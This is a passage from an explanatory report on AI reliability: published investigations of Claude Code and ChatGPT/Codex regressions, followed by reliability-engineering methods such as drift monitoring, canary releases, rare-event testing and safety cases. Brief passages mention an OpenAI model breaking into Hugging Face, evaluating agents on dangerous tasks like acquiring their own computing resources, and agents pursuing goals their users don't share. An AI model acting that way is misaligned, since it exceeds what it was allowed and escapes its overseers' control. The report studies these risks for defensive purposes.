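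The repeated deletions also kept the conversation from matching the cached copy, so each request used more computing. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An engineer reading both kinds of complaint would have had little reason to look for a single cause.

The mistake got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queueing on the servers and ran only for staff, so employees used a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how the program displays Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. An engineer who suspected the staff version and switched to the public one would still usually have seen nothing wrong.

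If the display change hid the bug in 90% of sessions, there would be a 35% chance that ten attempts to reproduce it all failed. Each attempt also required leaving a session idle for over an hour or simulating the delay. A run of healthy sessions may show only that the tester's conditions differ from the users', even though it looks like evidence that the users are mistaken.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. The company described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) often leaves sessions idle for an hour, or for a day or more, and had 11 of them open while writing about the bug.

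Once engineers knew where to look, they could see the mistake in the code. Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automatic reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic already knew this code was faulty, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt, limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regression, and released it with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, its engineers ran ablations on the lines of the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release.

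Anthropic says the instruction was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing a line from the full prompt is a good way to detect such an effect because everything else stays in place. Adding the same line to an empty prompt might have shown no effect. A drop on one evaluation out of many can still be due to chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, although both presumably answered the same questions. But deleting two sentences is such a small change that Anthropic didn't need stronger evidence.

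In September 2025, the company promised more sensitive evaluations. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users described.

### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal habits in its answers. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be checked too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the words in metaphors. One such metaphor in an answer is harmless, no evaluation score had fallen, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

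Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared answers by the settings that users had chosen, and found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

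The prompt explained part of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, and reward signals score each one. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

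Comparing answers to the same task was sensible, because a request for a fantasy story will produce goblins whatever the reward. But the comparison doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would help distinguish the two explanations. The distinction makes little difference to the repair, since either way the signal was reinforcing writing about goblins.

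The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if they had doubled from 10 to 20 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they might have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per 1,000 of the others. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so rewarding one can change the other, just as a training step on the clinic's message let a stranger's spam through.

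OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in the training data. Developers use some of a model's answers as examples for later training, so a model that often mentions goblins adds more mentions of them to the data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become more common, while most mentions of frogs were justified. Finding these examples was far easier than the data attribution described in earlier sections, because the unwanted behaviour was the use of particular words, which a text search could find.

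In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want to restore the habit.

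### What the location of the fault changed

| Investigation | Where the fault lay | Time until repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | A combination of training changes | About 5 days | Return to the previous weights |
| Claude, 2025 | Routing, a server setting, and a compiler bug | 30 days for the oldest fault | Corrected routing, reversed changes, an exact ranking |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A default setting, a coding mistake and an instruction | 47 days from the first change to the last repair | Reverse or correct each change |
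| Goblins | A reward signal, then the training data | More than 5 months | Remove the signal and filter the data, with an instruction in the meantime |

The system did not crash in any of the four cases. Its answers became worse or changed in style, and people noticed before any automatic measurement clearly showed a problem. This was largely true regardless of where the fault was. Faults in ordinary code could also be hard to find, as with the compiler bug, which changed its behaviour when engineers tried to observe it.

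The fault's location mattered more for the repair. Anthropic could delete an instruction or correct a line and leave everything else as it was. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was also quick, but it replaced the whole model, so OpenAI lost any improvements in the update and learned little about how to keep them without the flattery. A rollback was hardly an option for the goblin habit, which had grown over several models. Returning to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have meant losing months of progress to remove a verbal tic. The next model would also have learned the habit from the examples in the training data.

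A language model could find the caching mistake by reading the code. To trace the goblins, OpenAI had to compare large numbers of answers and scores, because nobody could have found them by reading the training program, which ran as written.

Anthropic's cases were also hard to trace because several faults overlapped, so a correct repair did not always end the complaints. When Anthropic restored the longer reasoning on 7 April, the caching bug was still active, so some users would have kept complaining about a less capable Claude. Anyone judging the first repair by the complaints alone might have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong.

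### The incidents that companies publish

Four investigations are a small sample, and the companies chose which ones to describe. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 account, quoted by Willison (2025), that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its systems. Public pressure often came before the explanations. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the instruction about goblins in Codex and joked about it before OpenAI explained where the goblins had come from. After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, and rejected the charge that it had not been open with users. Companies have also published accounts of more serious incidents, but in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few new details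 in OpenAI's technical report on one of its models breaking into Hugging Face.

Failures that nobody noticed, or that engineers never explained, are therefore probably more common than these accounts suggest. OpenAI did publish one investigation that found no main cause. After it released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, a growing number of users said Codex was getting worse, while the company's measurements showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team put all of OpenAI's staff on the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn new code on or off. The team traced individual complaints to the exact hardware that produced the answers. A small group spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

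The team investigating Codex found several small problems. The model performed slightly worse on evaluations when it ran on some older hardware. Codex summarises a conversation that becomes too long for the model to process, and accuracy fell with each summary in a session. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how tokens were chosen made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The team also ruled out some possible causes, including two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model and two months of changes to the prompt. It concluded that the most likely explanation was a combination of minor faults and changes in how people used Codex.

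The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a security routine that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The routine ran before the main program and silently deleted settings that other programs use to find their libraries. On some computers, programs started by Codex then used much slower libraries, and a test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. OpenAI's release notes confirmed that the fault had made some work more than ten times slower. The fault affected only people with certain setups, so it may account for few of the autumn's complaints, but it did make Codex worse for those people, for reasons unrelated to the model or its answers.

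## Which reliability-engineering methods help, and how far?

OpenAI's search for the cause of the Codex complaints turned up several small faults and missed at least one. When developers can't find every cause, they can still limit how often a system fails and how much harm each failure does:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Lowering any of these numbers helps, even if the fault stays in place. For example, instead of deleting blocked messages, the clinic could move them to a folder that staff read every evening. The spam filter would make the same mistakes, but staff would see wrongly blocked messages a few hours late instead of missing them entirely.

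In *Tutorial*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) applied to machine learning three principles that reliability engineers have long used for bridges and nuclear power plants: prevent failures, identify those that occur and their causes, and maintain the system by fixing them. They described many methods for prevention but called maintenance "largely open" because it was unclear how to tell when a model needs an update or how to update it safely. In *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) looked at 248 studies and similarly found a lot of work on testing but little on maintenance.

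*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents 28 tests of a system's data, model, infrastructure and monitoring, based on experience at Google. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so good monitoring can't make up for unchecked data. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. During this process, one team discovered that a thousand-line file that computed the model's inputs had no tests. The study didn't measure whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures.

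### The failure rate depends on the users

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the idea from a 1993 work by Musa on ordinary software. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and I(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 when it doesn't, the failure rate is

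failure rate = Σ Op(x) × I(x)

Nobody can list every possible email, so in practice a developer divides the emails into groups. Suppose the clinic merges with another one and the mix of mail changes.

| Kind of message | Failure rate | Share before the merger | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 1% | 90% | 60% |
| Booking reminders | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| Messages in other languages | 40% | 1% | 10% |
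| All messages | | 1.75% fail | 6.1% fail |

The overall failure rate has more than tripled, although the model is the same and is no worse on any kind of message.

The 40% is also the least certain figure in the table. A random test of 1,000 messages from before the merger would contain about ten in other languages. If the filter fails on four of those ten, the true failure rate for such messages could be from 12% to 74%, which puts the overall failure rate after the merger between 3.3% and 9.5%. A developer who expects the mix to change should test more of the rare messages than a random sample would contain, then weight the results by the expected shares.

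Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) remark in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. With a trained model, small changes in wording can also change the failure rate within a group of inputs, even when that group's share of all inputs stays the same.

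### Checking the data and recording versions

Breck and colleagues recommend writing down expectations about each input in a schema, a set of rules that a program can check. An adult's height, for example, should be between one and ten feet. For the clinic's filter, the schema might require that between 50% and 80% of legitimate messages come from a sender in the address book. A lookup function that always returns 0 would make this share 0% and break the rule. A function that returns the opposite answer would turn a share of 70% into 30% and also break the rule, but it would leave a share of 50% unchanged, so the check would miss the mistake.

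The limits need careful tuning. If a team runs 200 such checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, engineers will get an average of two false alarms a day and may start to ignore them. Checking data against a schema also won't show whether the labels are right.

Another check compares the inputs used in training with those in live use. The training code and the live service often calculate the same feature with separate programs, which can give different values that both look plausible. A developer records a sample of live inputs, recalculates their features with the training code and compares the results, which should be identical. This would catch the mismatch if someone had corrected the clinic's reversed lookup function in the live filter without retraining the model. The check needs no labels, and such mismatches had caused problems for many teams, yet Breck and colleagues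 found that it was one of the least used of their tests.

Engineers keep every version of the code, settings and training data, and record which ones produced each model, so that they can find out what changed when a check fails. Santhanam and colleagues stress that model and data versions must be kept in sync, or later changes to the model become hard to trace. Version records narrow the search and let a team go back to an earlier model, but they don't show why one dataset led to a worse model than another.

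### Releasing a little at a time

In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest. The developer raises the share gradually if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, and a new version has a fault that spoils one answer in 1,000.

| Share sent to the new version | Expected failures on the first day | Chance of seeing no failure |
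|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100 | Almost 0 |

A smaller share does less harm but gives the developer less evidence. The figures in the last column also hold only if someone recognises a failure when it occurs. Canary releases work best for failures that a machine can detect, such as a model that won't load because it relies on an operation the older servers don't have. They work less well when answers get somewhat worse, which is how Anthropic's 2025 faults went undetected. Canary releases also catch mistakes late. Breck and colleagues would rather find the same problems in earlier tests, when they are easier to fix.

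If a release goes wrong, engineers can limit how long the failure lasts by returning to the previous version, even before they understand the cause. Breck and colleagues advise practising rollbacks in normal conditions, so that engineers find any problems with the procedure before an emergency. But a rollback only restores the model. It can't recall an email that an AI agent has already sent or undo a refund it has paid.

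### Noticing that the inputs have changed

In ordinary software, according to Santhanam and colleagues, many systems can run adequately without monitoring, but for learned systems it is "not an option, but a required activity", because their behaviour can drift as the inputs change. A common measure of drift is the population stability index, which compares the old share p of each group with its new share q:

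PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

For the clinic's merger, routine letters add (0.60 − 0.90) × ln(0.60 / 0.90), or 0.12, to the index. Booking reminders add 0.25 and messages in other languages add 0.21, for a total of 0.58. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this total would trigger an alarm.

If the shares had moved only from 90%, 9% and 1% to 88%, 8% and 4%, the index would be 0.04, which counts as little change, but the failure rate would still rise from 1.75% to 2.9%. The index measures how much the mix has changed but ignores how often the model fails on each group. A developer who knows each group's failure rate should therefore also recalculate the overall rate from the new shares.

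Neither number can reveal concept shift, because detecting it requires new labels. Breck and colleagues suggest regularly having people label a sample of live inputs, or comparing predictions with outcomes that soon become known, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement.

### Letting the system decline to answer

A runtime check examines each input or output while the system is in use. Abstention means passing doubtful cases to a person or a safer program. The overconfident filter in the earlier calibration example got 22 of 100 verdicts wrong. If staff check its least confident verdicts by hand, the remaining verdicts contain fewer mistakes.

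| Verdicts the filter makes alone | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 22 | 22% |
| The 80 with confidence above 70% | 14 | 17.5% |
| The 50 with confidence above 90% | 5 | 10% |

Even when staff handle half of the mail, the filter misclassifies one in ten of the remaining messages, because its confidence scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well.

Saria and Subbaswamy describe two ways to judge an output without relying on the model's own confidence. One is to check whether the new input is close to any training examples, and the other is to check whether the model was accurate on the closest ones. A message in a language that was rare in the filter's training data would fail the first check. A booking reminder might pass it but fail the second if the filter had often misclassified similar reminders.

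In *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2019) detect unusual inputs by inserting autoencoders between a network's layers. The autoencoders learn to rebuild the values that valid inputs produce there. They rebuild the values from an unusual input badly, and the check rejects the input if the error exceeds a limit, typically two to four times the average on the training data. In a clothing classifier, the check caught at least 99% of handwritten digits and wrongly rejected about 2% of valid pictures. In one traffic-sign classifier, it caught 95% of company logos and wrongly rejected 10% of real signs.

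If one input in 100 is invalid, about nine in ten of the second classifier's rejections would be false alarms. This may be acceptable if a rejection only means that a person checks the input, but not if it makes a car brake each time. The invalid inputs in these tests were very different from the valid ones, and a blurred or damaged sign would be harder to tell apart from a valid input.

Rules can also check outputs, as Santhanam and colleagues suggest. The clinic could deliver every message from a sender in its address book, even if the filter marks it as spam. The filter would then never block a message from a known sender, but spam that forges one of those senders' addresses would get through.

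### How many clean tests show that a failure is rare?

Some failures are so harmful that even a low rate is unacceptable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that heavy use can make an unlikely event nearly certain. A failure that affects one request in a million will occur about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily requests.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that

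p < 3 / n

To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number needed rises to 4.7 million. Generating three million answers may be affordable, but a person who spent 30 seconds judging each would need 25,000 hours. An automatic judge is faster, but if it wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, people will have 3,000 false alarms to check.

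Engineers ran into this limit with ordinary software long ago. The usual target for a passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this target reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But testing can't show that software meets the target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies of it continuously would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

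According to Littlewood and Strigini, if engineers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Stronger claims about its reliability need other evidence, such as a record of similar products.

Finding and fixing failures one at a time gets slower as it goes, because the most frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In tests of one military control program, reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times 289 units of testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times 1,054. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier test record doesn't fully apply to the repaired program. It applies even less to a retrained model, in which every weight may have changed.

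More efficient sampling can help when a developer knows which failure to look for. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that devotes more of the testing to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the failure. Suppose a model starts 1,000 answers, and ten of them look risky after a few sentences. The method could continue each of those ten 50 times and give each continuation a fiftieth of the original answer's weight. If 25 of the 500 continuations end in the failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate is 25 / (50 × 1,000), or one in 2,000. A plain test of 1,000 answers would have a 61% chance of missing a failure that rare.

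Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to judge which answers look risky, so they don't have to train a second model. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. The resulting estimate still covers only the chosen failure and prompts.

### Do several models fail less often than one?

Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that one can fail without the system failing. If three models each have an error rate of p, their errors are independent, and the system takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

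error of the vote = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 5%, the vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if the three models always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 5% of the time, and the two extra models add nothing. (This treats each answer as simply right or wrong. When there are several wrong options, models that err differently may leave no majority at all.)

Butler and Finelli accept the assumption that physical breakdowns are independent, since engineers can put processors in separate boxes with separate power supplies. They reject this assumption for software, citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

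Versions can fail together even if their developers never make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each model has an error rate of 1% on the 90% of inputs that are easy and 41% on the 10% that are hard. Its overall error rate is again 5%. If the models' errors are independent within each group, the vote almost never fails on the easy inputs but fails on 37% of the hard ones. The vote's overall error rate is 3.7%, about five times what the simple formula predicts.

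In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. To see how such a correlation could affect a vote among three models, suppose they behave identically in a fraction r of cases and err independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then r.

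| Correlation between errors | Error of one model | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.77 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model when some of the models are weak. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select that answer. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

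Better models don't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Choosing models that differ may help, if a developer can tell which ones do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing it together, because texts with shared patterns compress into less space. They compared the wrong answers of 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a score where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The score was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. When pairs were grouped by how similar their writing was in meaning, the scores were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

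These results support using checks that work differently from the model. A calculator, a database lookup or a set of tests for generated code is less likely than a second language model to share the first model's errors.

### Agents have to get many steps right

An AI agent completes a task in a series of steps, so even a small failure rate per step can make many tasks fail. If a task has 50 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and the agent recovers from no mistakes, it finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its tasks. It would need a success rate of 99.9% per step to finish 95%. If it still succeeded at 99% of steps but noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would finish 78%.

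Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One set of 165 tasks involved browsing the web and handling files, and another set of 26 simulated customer service for an airline. The second set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted every task five times. For a task with success rate p, the researchers define consistency as

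consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average this over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five, because both are predictable. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Measuring how often an agent solves a task five times in a row can separate agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, and another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first succeeds five times in a row on 80% of the tasks, and the second on only 33%. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent but has to check every result from the second.

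Consistency was low for all the models, and the latest ones did not reliably improve on both sets. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The agents usually coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse with rephrased instructions. Calibration had clearly improved, but on the web and file tasks the agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than before, and some of the newest models had become worse at this. Over two years of models, a score combining consistency, robustness and confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

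Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. The newest models tested broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and relied on a language model to judge violations. Newer models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date.

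How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews everything it does, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Developers sometimes want an agent to fail, as when the task is dangerous, such as acquiring its own computing resources. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what can be concluded when an agent fails every test. Suppose the dangerous task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends it back to the start, developers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempted stages is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, they can be equally confident of that 1% limit for only 10 attempted stages. Both results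 assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

### Listing hazards and making a case

Engineers often start with failure-mode analysis to decide which of these protections to build. They list the ways a system could fail and score each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough order of priority. The list for the clinic's filter might begin like this.

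| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an appointment reminder | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Delivers an advertisement | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Stops working, so that all mail waits | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The filter delivers advertisements more often than it blocks reminders, but blocked reminders rank higher because they do more harm and nobody sees them. The scores are judgements, so small differences between their products mean little.

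A list of failures made for ordinary software may leave out those specific to learned models. According to *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), developers and lawyers tended to think of these failures as familiar attacks such as data theft. The paper therefore lists both deliberate attacks on models and failures that happen without an attacker.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The clinic might claim that its filter blocks fewer than one appointment reminder in 1,000. It could support this with a test of 3,000 reminders in which none were blocked. It would also have to state its assumption that next year's reminders will resemble those in the test, which a reviewer could then challenge.

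*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argued for direct evidence that a system is safe, which a safety case is meant to provide. Many certification schemes instead require developers to follow certain practices, and a developer can follow all of them and still produce an unsafe system. But one wrong assumption can invalidate a safety case, and the people who write it usually want the system approved.

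Formal standards do not remove the difficulty of testing for rare failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Newer standards address learned components more directly. UL 4600, for self-driving vehicles, is built around a safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles.

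### Failures that nobody has thought of

Critics can object that these methods assume known hazards and stable use. A schema contains only the rules someone wrote, and a failure-mode table includes only the failures someone listed. A measured failure rate holds only for the sampled mix of inputs. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their measures could create false confidence, because developers might raise the scores without fixing the underlying problems or treat a good score as enough reason to release a system. An agent could also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

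Developers can estimate how likely an unknown kind of failure is without knowing what it is. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 test sessions with a coding agent and sees nine kinds of failure, four of them exactly once. Each of those four sessions showed a kind of failure that none of the other 1,999 did, so the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953. Biologists also use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see.

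A developer who checks such an estimate after every session, and stops testing as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, prevent this with an imaginary bet. To show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and after each session multiplies it by

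1 + λ(u − x)

where x is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true chance is u or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks. With u = 1% and λ = 1, the stake passes 20 after 302 sessions without a new failure, almost the same number as the 3 / n rule gives. A single new failure would cut the stake to a hundredth, so smaller bets are often wiser. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because the chance of a new failure falls as testing goes on.

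On records of real programming sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking. The method still needs a person or program that can recognise a new failure. It also treats all failures alike, so the remaining 1% could be untidy formatting or deleted databases.

Some protections also work against hazards nobody has listed. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever goes wrong inside the model, and a rollback can end a failure nobody understands.

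The objection about stable use is harder to answer. Li and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. They extend it to cases where the test tasks differ from those in real use, but only if the developer knows how they differ. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models* notes that prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards can make catastrophic failures much more common.

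Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, and liked neither: accept a lower reliability target that tests can confirm, or give up on confirming reliability by experiment. A lower target is sometimes reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients.
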